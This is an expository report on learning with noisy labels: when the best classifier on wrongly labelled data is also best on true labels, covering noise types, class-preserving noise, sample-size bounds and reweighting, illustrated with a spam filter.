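# Label noise and risk minimisation: when the best classifier on noisy labels is also the best on clean labels

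## Risk, its minimiser and the kinds of label noise

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data from which a program learns to classify things. To build a spam filter, for example, designers collect old messages, each labelled "spam" or "not spam", and a learning program searches for a rule that fits those labels and will also work on new mail. The labels come from users who press a "report spam" button, but users leave a good deal of junk unreported and occasionally report a newsletter they signed up for. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) dates the start of statistical work on the problem to 1966, when Lachenbruch examined how wrong labels affect discriminant analysis, a classical method for telling two groups apart. Much of the theory since then concerns whether the rule with the fewest errors against the recorded labels also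 has the fewest errors against the true ones.

### Classifiers and their risk

A classifier is a function f that assigns a class to every input x. For the filter, x is a description of a message, such as the words it contains. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk R(f) is the expected loss over the population of inputs, so under the 0-1 loss it is the probability of an error.

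Nobody can compute the risk directly, because that would require the entire population of messages. Learning programs instead choose the classifier with the lowest empirical risk, which is the share of errors on the examples they have. This is called empirical risk minimisation. The program chooses from a hypothesis class, which is a set of classifiers such as all linear rules or all decision trees up to a certain depth. The minimiser is the classifier in that class with the lowest risk.

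The Bayes classifier predicts the most probable label at every input, and no classifier has a lower 0-1 risk. Let p(x) be the true probability that a message with description x is spam. If p(x) is 0.7, the Bayes classifier flags every such message and is wrong on about 30 per cent of them, and no rule that uses only x can do better. If the input always determines the true label, the data are separable and the Bayes classifier makes no errors. The Bayes classifier may well lie outside the hypothesis class.

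When some labels are wrong, a classifier f has two risks. The clean risk R(f) measures its errors against the true labels, and the noisy risk R̃(f) measures them against the recorded labels. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, illustrate the difference with eight images from a web search for chihuahuas, four of which are muffins. A classifier that distinguishes dogs from muffins perfectly has a clean accuracy of 100 per cent and a noisy accuracy of 50 per cent.

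### Kinds of label noise

The transition matrix gives the probability that an example of each true class is recorded as each class, so with c classes it has c rows and c columns. With two classes, it is determined by ρ₊, the rate at which truly positive examples (here, spam) are mislabelled, and ρ₋, the rate for truly negative ones.

We can classify most of the label noise in the literature by two properties of the matrix. Noise is uniform if the matrix is the same at every input, and non-uniform otherwise. Noise is symmetric if every class has the same error rate and all the wrong labels are equally likely; otherwise it is asymmetric. The table shows some kinds of uniform noise for a filter with three folders. Each cell gives the probabilities of the recorded labels "spam", "promotion" and "personal", in that order.

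| True class | Symmetric | Pairwise (asymmetric) | Circular (asymmetric) | Asymmetric, no zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Promotion | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.70, 0 | 0, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Personal | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.30, 0, 0.70 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |

Pairwise noise confuses particular pairs of classes. Circular noise is a special case where some examples of each class are labelled as the next class, and some of the last class as the first. The right-hand matrix, an example from Toner and Storkey, has the same error rate in every class but is asymmetric because some mistakes are more likely than others. Pairwise noise is a more realistic test for image classifiers than symmetric noise, and *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes it as harder because the wrong labels are visually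 plausible.

Non-uniform noise is more often called "instance-dependent". *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines it as noise in which two examples of the same class can have different chances of a wrong label, depending on how difficult each one is. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard case and contrasts it with crowdsourced image labelling, where whole classes resemble each other. Non-uniform noise can still be symmetric if both classes share the same rate ρ(x) at each input x, even though that rate varies between inputs. This scheme does not cover an adversary who chooses which labels to falsify.

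Papers on label noise define "uniform" differently. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, use it only when every example has the same error rate, and call the noise class-conditional when the two classes have different rates. Toner and Storkey use "uniform" for any noise matrix that does not depend on the input, which includes class-conditional noise. A theorem of Ghosh and colleagues about uniform noise therefore gives no guarantee for a spam filter whose users fail to report much of the spam but rarely report real mail. This report uses "uniform" in Toner and Storkey's wider sense, and "symmetric uniform noise" for noise with the same error rate everywhere and errors spread evenly over the other classes. For two classes, Cannings and colleagues call the latter "homogeneous" noise, while Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification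 Under Label Noise*, uses the computer science term "random classification noise".

Applied work still uses an older set of names for the kinds of label noise. In the usual definitions, which *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) follows, noise is "completely at random" if errors depend on neither the class nor the input, "at random" if they depend on the class alone, and "not at random" if they depend on both. Diochnos uses the same names but counts random errors that depend on the input as "at random" and reserves "not at random" for errors made by an adversary.

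Papers lay out the matrix differently, and this affects a common assumption, diagonal dominance. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give each true class a row, as in the table above, and call a matrix diagonally dominant if, for every true class, the correct label is the one most likely to be recorded. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) gives each true class a column but still compares entries along rows, so it requires each label to be more likely to be recorded for its own class than for any other. For two classes, the first condition requires both ρ₊ and ρ₋ to be below one half, while the second requires only that their sum be less than one. If users miss 60 per cent of spam and wrongly report 10 per cent of real mail, only the second condition holds. Most spam is recorded as "not spam",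 but the labels still carry information because a report is four times as likely for spam as for real mail.

### Three things that noise may leave intact

The claim that learning withstands label noise can mean any of three things. Noise may preserve the ranking of all classifiers, so that a lower noisy risk always goes with a lower clean risk. It may preserve the Bayes classifier, which is the best of all possible classifiers. Or it may preserve the best classifier in the hypothesis class, which is the one a practitioner hopes to find. Noise that preserves the ranking also preserves the other two, but noise that preserves the Bayes classifier does not necessarily preserve the ranking or the best classifier in the class.

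Suppose a spam filter sees only the number of suspicious words in a message. Half of all mail has none and is legitimate, 20 per cent has one and is spam, 10 per cent has two and consists of newsletters that users asked for, and the remaining 20 per cent has three and is spam. The hypothesis class contains only threshold rules, which flag messages with at least a set number of suspicious words. Users fail to report 40 per cent of both the one-word and the three-word spam, and they never report legitimate mail, so the noise is uniform and asymmetric, with ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.

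| Rule | Clean risk | Noisy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 60% | 76% |
| Flag from one word | 10% | 26% |
| Flag from two words | 30% | 30% |
| Flag from three words | 20% | 20% |
| Flag nothing | 40% | 24% |
| Bayes classifier: flag one or three words (not a threshold rule) | 0% | 16% |

The Bayes classifier has the lowest error rate in both columns. Among the threshold rules, the clean minimiser flags at one or more words and the noisy minimiser at three or more. Using the noisy minimiser instead of the clean one doubles the true error rate. Measured against the recorded labels, even a filter that flags nothing has a lower error rate than the one-word threshold.

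On the true labels, flagging the one-word spam lowers the risk by 20 points, and flagging the newsletters raises it by 10. No threshold rule can flag the one-word spam without also flagging the newsletters, so flagging both is better than flagging neither. On the recorded labels, 40 per cent of that spam counts as legitimate, so flagging it lowers the risk by only 4 points, while flagging the newsletters still raises it by 10. Flagging neither is now better. The noise changes how much each decision affects the risk, even though the right decision for each kind of message stays the same. This matters for a restricted class of classifiers, which must trade such decisions against one another. If spam and legitimate mail had the same error rate, below one half, every effect would shrink by the same factor and the ranking of classifiers would stay the same.

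The hypothesis class can also be a short list. Toner and Storkey study choosing among snapshots of a neural network, saved after each pass through the training data, by their accuracy on held-out noisy labels. The choice depends on how the candidates rank under noise, and the Bayes classifier is unlikely to be among them.

### Noise tolerance and class-preserving noise

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, supply the formal definition for the practitioner's case. Let f\* be the minimiser of the clean risk under some loss and f̃\* the minimiser of the noisy risk under the same loss. Risk minimisation under that loss is noise-tolerant if

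P[f\*(x) = y] = P[f̃\*(x) = y],

where y is the true label. The definition compares accuracies and leaves the functions free to differ. Some filters compute a score and flag a message when the score is positive; if noise halves every score, the function has changed and no decision has. The two minimisers may even disagree about particular messages. Had one-word spam and newsletters each made up 15 per cent of the mail in the example, thresholds of one and three words would have had the same clean risk, and swapping one for the other would have cost nothing.

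Noise tolerance guarantees only that the classifier minimising risk on noisy labels does as well on clean labels as the one minimising risk on clean labels. If the hypothesis class is poor, both can be bad. Tolerance also depends on the loss. Minimising the 0-1 loss is computationally hard, so most training uses a smoother or convex surrogate loss, which may not be noise-tolerant even when the 0-1 loss is.

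The Bayes classifier for the recorded labels is also optimal on clean labels exactly when the noise is class-preserving, meaning that the most probable recorded label at every input is also the most probable true label. Zhu and colleagues call a problem with this property "immune" to label noise. The condition is sufficient because the best classifier for the recorded labels predicts the most probable recorded label at every input. It is also necessary, because if the most probable recorded and true labels differ on some positive share of the population, the noisy minimiser predicts a less probable true label there, which raises its clean risk above the minimum. Toner and Storkey designed the definition to be the weakest condition under which the Bayes classifier remains optimal on clean labels.

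If a restricted class happens to contain the right rules, the best classifier in it can occasionally be the same on noisy and clean labels even when the noise is not class-preserving. For instance, if the only errors in the example were users reporting 60 per cent of the newsletters, the noise would not be class-preserving, but the one-word threshold would still be the best threshold on the recorded labels.

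Whether noise is class-preserving depends on the data as well as on the matrix. For two classes, write p̃(x) for the probability that the recorded label at x is "spam". The condition that Cannings and colleagues derive follows from the identity

2p̃(x) − 1 = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)(2p(x) − 1) − (ρ₊ − ρ₋),

where the rates may themselves vary with x. The quantity 2p(x) − 1 is the lead of spam over legitimate mail. Noise shrinks the lead by the factor 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ and then shifts it by the difference between the rates. If the rates are equal there is no shift, and any rate below one half is class-preserving. With ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0, a message that is certainly spam keeps a lead of 0.2. A message with p(x) = 0.7 has a recorded probability of only 0.42, and the majority label flips. The same habits among users are therefore harmless to the Bayes classifier in the example, where the data are separable,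 and harmful once the mail includes ambiguous messages.

With more classes, Zhu and colleagues prove that for separable data the noise is class-preserving exactly when the matrix is diagonally dominant (in their sense) at every input. When classes overlap, noise can more easily change which class is most likely. Suppose a message is spam with probability 0.40, a promotion with probability 0.38 and personal with probability 0.22. The right-hand matrix in the table of noise kinds changes these to 0.342, 0.354 and 0.304, so "promotion" overtakes "spam" even though every class has the same error rate. Zhu and colleagues also show that noise is class-preserving for every possible distribution only if it is symmetric at each input, though its rate may vary between inputs.

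Separability depends partly on what counts as the true label. Manwani and Sastry suggest treating the Bayes classifier's predictions as the clean labels. The natural overlap between classes then becomes another source of noise, and the ideal data are separable by construction. This is legitimate, but clean risk then measures agreement with the Bayes classifier rather than with whether a message really was spam.

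### Unlimited data and finite samples

Everything so far concerns the population, that is, what a learner would choose with unlimited noisy data. A finite sample brings a separate difficulty, because the empirical risk only approximates the noisy risk and a classifier can look best by luck. More data cure this, at a price that rises with the noise. Diochnos sets out the classic result for two classes, symmetric uniform noise and a finite hypothesis class H that contains the true rule. If ρ < 1/2 is a known upper bound on the error rate, then

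2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ)²)

examples are enough for empirical risk minimisation to reach a clean risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Compared with the same formula at ρ = 0, the requirement is 25 times as large at an error rate of 0.4 and 100 times as large at 0.45.

If the clean and noisy risks have different population minimisers, collecting more data does not remove the difference. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for learners who ignore the noise. One term of the bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. The other stays fixed and covers the inputs where the recorded labels carry too little signal, including all those where the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers differ.

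Cannings and colleagues simulated points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, with nine tenths of the points in one class, and flipped 30 per cent of the labels at random. The Bayes classifier has a risk of 7.0 per cent on this problem. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, a standard method for drawing boundaries between classes, performed well despite the noise, particularly in large samples. Linear discriminant analysis did not, and its risk stayed well above the Bayes risk however large the sample. Noise of this kind preserves the ranking of all classifiers by 0-1 risk, but discriminant analysis fits a bell curve to each recorded class instead of searching for the lowest 0-1 risk, and the wrong labels distort the fit.

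Sampling error also affects the choice among saved snapshots of a network. Toner and Storkey's theory assumes an arbitrarily large held-out set. In practice, every snapshot is scored on the same finite set, so the errors in the scores are correlated. If that set is small, the snapshot with the best score may not even have the lowest noisy risk.

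## Symmetric uniform noise keeps the ranking of classifiers

Suppose users mislabel 30 per cent of their spam and 30 per cent of their legitimate mail, regardless of what the messages contain. The threshold rules of the earlier example, with clean risks from 10 to 60 per cent, then have noisy risks from 34 to 54 per cent. Flagging from one word is still the best rule, and the other four stay in the same order. For any data and any set of classifiers, symmetric uniform noise makes the noisy risk a straight-line function of the clean risk, so the ranking stays the same as long as that line slopes upwards.

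### The identity for two classes

Take a classifier f and flip each label with probability ρ, regardless of the message and its class. The prediction can disagree with the recorded label in two ways. Either f is wrong and the label survives, which has probability (1 − ρ)R(f), or f is right and the label flips, which has probability ρ(1 − R(f)). If f is wrong and the label flips as well, the two errors cancel and f appears to be right. Adding the two cases gives

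R̃(f) = (1 − ρ)R(f) + ρ(1 − R(f)) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R(f).

We can multiply the probabilities because a label is equally likely to be flipped whether f is right or wrong. This requires the same label error rate for both classes and all inputs. If labels are wrong more often on the messages that f misclassifies, the formula gains a covariance term, and the noisy risk is no longer a linear function of the clean risk.

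For two classifiers f and g, the constant ρ cancels:

R̃(f) − R̃(g) = (1 − 2ρ)(R(f) − R(g)).

At a label error rate ρ of 30 per cent, a gap of ten points in clean risk becomes a gap of four points in noisy risk. Whenever ρ is below one half, the classifier with the lower clean risk also has the lower noisy risk, and classifiers that tie on clean labels also tie on noisy ones.

The ranking is preserved even when the best classifier makes many errors on clean labels. Diochnos stresses that the identity holds when no rule in the hypothesis class fits the true labels, and Manwani and Sastry prove noise tolerance for the 0-1 loss under symmetric uniform noise without assuming that such a rule exists. Their theorem for non-uniform noise does require a classifier with zero clean risk. The true classes may also overlap, because the derivation does not assume that the input determines the label.

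Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced this noise model in *Learning From Noisy Examples* with the story of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from examples of travellers whom colleagues have searched. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's stash, and sometimes an innocent traveller is carrying contraband that someone else hid. The model gives both mistakes the same probability, which is a strong assumption even in the story, since missed stashes are presumably more common. Angluin and Laird also assume that errors affect only the labels. If they also corrupted the descriptions of travellers, the learner would be testing its rules on the wrong population.

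### More than two classes

With c classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong labels, a correct prediction still disagrees with the recorded label with probability ρ. A wrong prediction agrees with it only if the label happens to move to the very class that f predicted, which has probability ρ/(c − 1). So

R̃(f) = (1 − R(f))ρ + R(f)(1 − ρ/(c − 1)) = R(f)(1 − cρ/(c − 1)) + ρ.

Because the noise is spread evenly over the wrong labels, every wrong prediction has the same chance of matching the noisy label. A filter that files spam under "promotion" therefore gains exactly as many accidental matches, on average, as one that files it under "personal".

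The slope is positive when ρ is below (c − 1)/c. With ten classes, the best classifier stays the same even when 80 per cent of the labels are wrong, because the true label appears 20 per cent of the time and each wrong one only about 9 per cent. The table gives the limit for several numbers of classes, along with the share of a difference in clean risk that remains in the noisy risk at an error rate of 40 per cent.

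| Classes | Order survives below | Share of a clean difference left at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 56% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

At the limit, every recorded label is equally likely whatever the true one, so all classifiers have the same noisy risk and the data are useless. Above it, the line slopes downwards, so the classifier with the highest clean risk has the lowest noisy risk. For two classes, as Angluin and Laird point out, the labels then carry information about the opposite of the true rule. A learner who knew that the rate was above one half could reverse every label.

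Toner and Storkey checked the identity on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, after corrupting 36 per cent of the labels symmetrically. They trained a neural network for around 100 passes through the data and plotted its noisy accuracy against its clean accuracy after each pass. For ten classes and ρ = 0.36, the identity predicts

noisy accuracy = 0.04 + 0.6 × clean accuracy,

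so a perfect network would score 64 per cent on the noisy labels and a guessing one 10 per cent on either set. The points fell almost exactly on this line. Since Toner and Storkey injected the noise themselves, a large enough test set was bound to reproduce the line, and the plot is no evidence that real labelling errors are symmetric. It does illustrate that the identity applies to a classifier however one trains it. This network learned by minimising cross-entropy, the usual smooth loss for neural networks, which offers no such protection against noise.

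Noisy held-out labels can therefore help decide when to stop training. In another set of MNIST runs with symmetric noise and cross-entropy, Toner and Storkey kept the snapshot with the highest accuracy on noisy held-out labels and reached an average clean accuracy of 88.4 per cent. Choosing with clean held-out labels gave 88.3 per cent, and training to the end gave 34.2 per cent. They also gradually raised the rate of symmetric noise on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images in ten classes. Snapshots chosen with noisy labels were as good as those chosen with clean labels until the rate reached 90 per cent, when the results abruptly diverged, as the formula predicts.

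### The price in data

The ranking survives in the population, but a learner with a finite sample has to detect differences that the noise has shrunk. The sample bound given earlier, for a finite class H that contains the true rule, comes from Angluin and Laird. To bring the clean risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it asks for a sample size of

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ_b)²),

where ρ_b is the known upper limit on the error rate.

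The identity gives the true rule a noisy risk of exactly ρ, and gives any bad rule, meaning one with a clean risk of at least ε, a noisy risk of at least ρ + ε(1 − 2ρ). The gap between them is therefore at least ε(1 − 2ρ_b). If every rule's disagreement rate on the sample is within half this gap of its noisy risk, no bad rule can have a lower disagreement rate than the true one. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of independent observations is far from its expected value. For any single rule, the probability of a deviation larger than half the gap is at most 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2ρ_b)²/2). The probability that at least one of the |H| rules deviates this much is at most |H| times that value. Setting this product equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound on the sample size.

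For 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 13,000 examples at ρ_b = 0.1 and about 212,000 at ρ_b = 0.4. If the true noise rate equals ρ_b, then in the first case the true rule disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels and a bad rule with at least 14 per cent, so the learner must measure each disagreement rate to within two percentage points. In the second case the rates are 40 per cent and at least 41 per cent, so the learner must measure each to within half a point. The number of rules matters much less because it enters through a logarithm. Increasing it from a thousand to a million would raise the first sample size only to about 22,000. For infinite classes, a measure of the richness of the class, usually its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, replaces the logarithm. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

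The same argument works if H contains no perfect rule. If a rule's clean risk is ε higher than that of the best rule in H, its noisy risk is ε(1 − 2ρ) higher, so the same number of examples brings the learner to within ε of the best rule in H.

Angluin and Laird start from the requirement for perfect labels, ln(|H|/δ)/ε, which is about 200 examples for the same 1,000 rules. Their bound for noisy labels gives about 8,500 even when ρ_b = 0, so most of the increase from 200 to 13,000 does not depend on the number of wrong labels. A learner with perfect labels can discard a rule at its first mistake, but when labels are noisy, even the true rule appears to make mistakes. The learner then has to compare error rates, which the proof does by measuring every rate separately. Laird later improved the bound by replacing 1/ε² with 1/ε. This is possible because wrong labels count equally against a bad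 rule and the true rule wherever the two make the same prediction, so only the inputs where they disagree affect the comparison.

The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² is harder to escape. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, proved that for several natural classes, including those that divide space with a flat boundary, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to

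d log(1/ε) / (ε(1 − 2ρ)²),

where d is the VC dimension and the error rate stays clear of zero. They compare two quantities of information: how much a learner needs in order to single out the true rule, and how much one noisy label can supply. The second shrinks with the square of 1 − 2ρ as the rate approaches one half. The lower bound applies even to a learner who knows the distribution of inputs and the error rate, and it matches what Laird's analysis achieves as ε shrinks. At high error rates, then, the demand for data is a feature of the problem, and a cleverer algorithm will not remove it.

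With enough data, a learner can still reach any accuracy at any noise rate below one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* contrasts this with errors that an adversary chooses, where the noise rate essentially limits the accuracy that any learner can reach.

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can still take too long. Angluin and Laird show this for rules that simply require every feature on some list to be present. Finding the best such list for a noisy sample would also solve the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, and no known algorithm solves that quickly in general. Diochnos notes that if a rule depends only on how many features are present, a majority vote among the examples with each count finds the minimiser in one pass. For rules built from many short conditions, Angluin and Laird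 give a fast method that tests each condition separately instead of searching for the overall minimiser. Many other efficient algorithms have versions that tolerate this noise, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). Practitioners more often switch to a convex surrogate loss, which can fail under the same noise that preserves the 0-1 ranking.

### Reading the noise rate from the best classifier

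The sample bound requires an upper limit on the noise rate ρ, which the customs official may not have. If the hypothesis class contains a perfect classifier, the official can get this limit from the noisy data. A perfect classifier has a clean risk of zero, so its noisy risk is exactly ρ, and any classifier that makes errors has a higher noisy risk. The lowest noisy risk in the class is therefore ρ, so the official can estimate how often searches go wrong without repeating any.

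With a finite sample, it is hard to know how precise the estimate must be, because a noise rate close to one half requires far more data. Angluin and Laird therefore guess an upper limit on the noise rate, trying 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on. Each new guess halves the distance to one half and uses a larger sample. The procedure stops when the lowest disagreement rate in the sample falls below the current guess by a safety margin, which also halves each time.

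If the true rate is 0.3 and the 1,000 rules are the same, the first guess is too low, and the margin makes the procedure very unlikely to accept it. The procedure may accept the second guess, 0.375, and otherwise almost certainly accepts the third, 0.4375. With the sample sizes that Diochnos calculates for δ = 0.05, all three rounds together use about 8,400 examples.

However, a loose limit increases the number of examples needed later. The sample bound is about 543,000 examples at ρ_b = 0.4375, compared with 53,000 at the true rate of 0.3. Diochnos proves that the limit's distance from one half is always at least a quarter of the true rate's distance, so using the limit multiplies the number of examples by at most 16.

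If the class contains no perfect classifier, the lowest noisy risk depends on both the label error rate ρ and the best classifier's risk on clean labels. A lowest noisy risk of 30 per cent could come from a label error rate of 30 per cent and a perfect classifier, or from a label error rate of 20 per cent and a best classifier that is wrong on one message in six. The lowest noisy risk is still an upper bound on ρ when ρ is less than one half, because no classifier can then have a noisy risk below ρ.

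### Why no other noise gives the same guarantee

Toner and Storkey also prove the converse. If the noisy minimiser is also the clean minimiser for every data distribution and every set of classifiers, then the noise must be symmetric, uniform and class-preserving. Because the set can contain just two classifiers, this condition is equivalent to preserving the order of every pair, including ties. The proof uses distributions simple enough to reveal any irregularity in the transition matrix.

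1. **Put all the data at one input.** A classifier then amounts to the single label it predicts there, and its risk is one minus the probability of that label. To preserve the order of classifiers, the noise must preserve the order of the label probabilities, whatever those probabilities are.

2. **Make all the true labels equally likely.** Every prediction is now equally good, so the recorded labels must be equally likely too. This forces each column of the transition matrix to sum to one, when each row stands for a true class. With two classes, it already forces ρ₊ = ρ₋. If users miss 40 per cent of spam and never report legitimate mail, a message with even odds of being spam has only a 30 per cent chance of a spam label, and the tie is broken.

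3. **Make one class certain.** All the other labels have probability zero and tie, so they must also tie after the noise. The wrong labels in each row must therefore be equally likely. The asymmetric matrix with no zero entries in the earlier table passes the second test and fails this one: it turns certain spam into "promotion" 30 per cent of the time and into "personal" 20 per cent.

4. **Combine the two conditions.** Call the common wrong-label probability in row k a_k. Row k and column k share their diagonal entry and both sum to one, so (c − 1)a_k equals the sum of the a's in all the other rows. Each a_k is then the average of all of them, which is possible only if they are all equal. The noise at this input is symmetric, and its rate must be below (c − 1)/c or the order would be lost or reversed.

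5. **Compare two inputs.** It remains to show that the rate is the same everywhere. Toner and Storkey use a covariance identity for this, but a small example shows the reason. Let 40 per cent of the mail be of a kind with an error rate of 0.1 and 60 per cent of a kind with an error rate of 0.3, and let the true labels be certain. One filter misjudges only the first kind and another only the second. The first filter is better on the true labels, with a risk of 40 per cent against 60, but on the recorded labels it has a risk of 54 per cent against 46.

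In this last example the noise is symmetric and class-preserving at every input, and the ranking reverses only because the noise rate varies between inputs. An average rate below one half guarantees even less. Angluin and Laird describe a population in which the true rule labels everything positive. A tenth of the examples have an error rate of 0.6 and the rest have a rate of 0.48, for an average of 0.492. The true rule disagrees with 49.2 per cent of the noisy labels, while a rule that wrongly labels the first group negative disagrees with only 47.2 per cent.

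### When other noise does no harm

The converse says that for any other kind of noise, there is some distribution and some set of classifiers where minimising risk on the noisy labels picks the wrong classifier. That noise may still be harmless in a particular application, such as a spam filter. Class-preserving noise, for instance, does no harm when the candidates include the Bayes classifier. The proof of the converse uses populations with a single input and choices between two bad classifiers, which few practitioners would recognise as their own problem.

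Toner and Storkey found both outcomes on the same noisy dataset by changing only the set of classifiers. Pairwise noise had corrupted 42 per cent of the labels. Among decision trees of increasing depth, the depth with the best noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18 per cent below the best available. For a neural network, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same point in training.

Stopping training based on accuracy on noisy labels matched or beat stopping based on accuracy on clean labels in 93 per cent of settings, across ten noisy datasets and six training losses, including many cases of asymmetric and non-uniform noise. The standard for a match was generous, since overlapping error ranges over three runs were enough. In one setting, an average of 54 per cent counted as matching 75 per cent because the runs stopped using noisy labels varied widely. Most of the averages are close,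 though. Toner and Storkey had expected stopping based on noisy labels to do much worse outside the symmetric uniform case, and they conclude that their theory does not yet explain why neural networks do so well.

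## Unequal error rates between classes: how they move the minimiser and how to move it back

Users of a spam filter probably mislabel one kind of mail more often than the other. Suppose they leave 40 per cent of spam unreported and wrongly report 10 per cent of legitimate mail, so that ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.1. Such asymmetric noise can change the ranking of classifiers because it has the same effect as weighting the two kinds of error unequally. A learner who knows the rates can reverse this effect.

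### The shifted threshold

A message with description x can get a "spam" label in two ways. Either it is spam and a user reports it, which has probability (1 − ρ₊)p(x), or it is legitimate and a user reports it anyway, which has probability ρ₋(1 − p(x)). Adding the two gives

p̃(x) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p(x).

As p(x) runs from 0 to 1, p̃(x) runs from ρ₋ to 1 − ρ₊, or from 0.1 to 0.6 in the example. If the two rates sum to less than one, the line slopes upwards and a message that is more likely to be spam is also more likely to have a spam label. However, p̃ does not cross one half where p does. The Bayes classifier for the recorded labels flags a message when p̃(x) is above 1/2, which means

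p(x) > (1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

With rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The filter that best fits the recorded labels therefore lets through every message with a 50 to 80 per cent chance of being spam. If users missed 60 per cent of spam instead of 40, the threshold would be 1.33, and the best filter for the recorded labels would never flag anything.

The shift does no harm if no messages lie between the old threshold and the new one. In separable data p(x) is always 0 or 1, so every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same decisions. The new threshold is above 0 when ρ₋ is below one half, and below 1 when ρ₊ is below one half. If both rates are below one half, the perfect classifier therefore has the lowest noisy risk of all classifiers, so it is the noisy minimiser in any hypothesis class that contains it. The threshold rules in the report's first example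 went wrong on separable data because none of them was perfect.

Ghosh and colleagues used a breast cancer dataset that is nearly linearly separable. They mislabelled 40 per cent of one class and 20 per cent of the other. A linear classifier trained on these noisy labels to minimise the 0-1 loss was 95.4 per cent accurate on clean test data, compared with 95.8 per cent after training on clean labels.

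### Noise as a change in the cost of errors

A restricted class may contain only classifiers that make both kinds of error. Let π be the share of mail that is spam, m(f) the share of spam that filter f misses, and a(f) the share of legitimate mail that it flags (its false-alarm rate). The clean risk is πm(f) + (1 − π)a(f).

If a message is truly spam, a filter that flags it disagrees with the recorded label with probability ρ₊, and a filter that misses it disagrees with probability 1 − ρ₊. A miss therefore adds 1 − 2ρ₊ to the expected number of disagreements. By the same argument, a false alarm adds 1 − 2ρ₋. The noisy risk is

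R̃(f) = πρ₊ + (1 − π)ρ₋ + (1 − 2ρ₊)πm(f) + (1 − 2ρ₋)(1 − π)a(f).

The first two terms are the same for every filter. The other two weight a miss by 0.2 and a false alarm by 0.8, so minimising the noisy risk treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. Flagging a message therefore lowers the noisy risk only if 0.2p(x) exceeds 0.8(1 − p(x)), which gives the threshold of 0.8.

Suppose half of all mail is spam and the designers must choose between two filters. Filter A catches most spam but often flags legitimate mail. Filter B flags mail less readily.

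| Filter | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Clean risk | Noisy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.31 |

Filter B makes 50% more errors than A on the true labels, yet its noisy risk is lower. The increase in clean risk is limited when both label error rates are below one half. Here the weights differ by a factor of four, so the noisy minimiser's clean risk is at most four times the lowest in the class.

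If ρ₊ is above one half, the weight on misses becomes negative. A filter then lowers its noisy risk by missing spam, even when the data are separable. The repairs below still work, because they require only that the two rates sum to less than one.

### Reweighting the recorded classes

In a sample of 10,000 messages, A flags on average 2,700 that users recorded as legitimate and passes 700 that they recorded as spam. B flags 1,425 and passes 1,675. If every disagreement counts equally, B does better, with 3,100 disagreements to A's 3,400. But many of the 2,700 are spam that nobody reported, so a disagreement over a message recorded as legitimate is weaker evidence of a mistake than one over a message recorded as spam, and should count for less.

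Ghosh and colleagues derive the right discount. Keep the loss on examples recorded as positive, and multiply the loss on examples recorded as negative by

k = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₋ + ρ₊),

which here is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. A then scores 700 + 0.54 × 2,700, or about 2,154, and B about 2,442, so A wins.

With this weighting, missing a spam message instead of flagging it adds (1 − ρ₊) − kρ₊ to the expected loss, and flagging a legitimate message instead of passing it adds k(1 − ρ₋) − ρ₋. The formula for k makes these amounts equal, at 0.385 in the example. The weighted noisy risk is then a constant plus 0.385 times the clean risk, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as the clean risk, whatever the hypothesis class. Ghosh and colleagues prove this for any symmetric loss, including the 0-1 loss.

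Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues had already proved the result for the 0-1 loss in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, using weights of 0.65 and 0.35, which are in the same ratio. Their second weight, (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, is also the correct threshold for p̃(x). A message with even odds of being spam has p̃(x) = 0.35, so a learner who has estimated p̃ can leave the training unchanged and flag messages when p̃(x) is above 0.35 instead of 0.5.

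Natarajan and colleagues extend the weighting to convex surrogate losses, which covers two methods practitioners already used: weighted logistic regression and support vector machines with unequal penalties. This guarantee is weaker because it compares the result with the Bayes classifier and includes a term for how far the hypothesis class falls short of the best possible weighted surrogate risk. If the hypothesis class is poor, more data does not remove that term, and the method may still select a filter like B.

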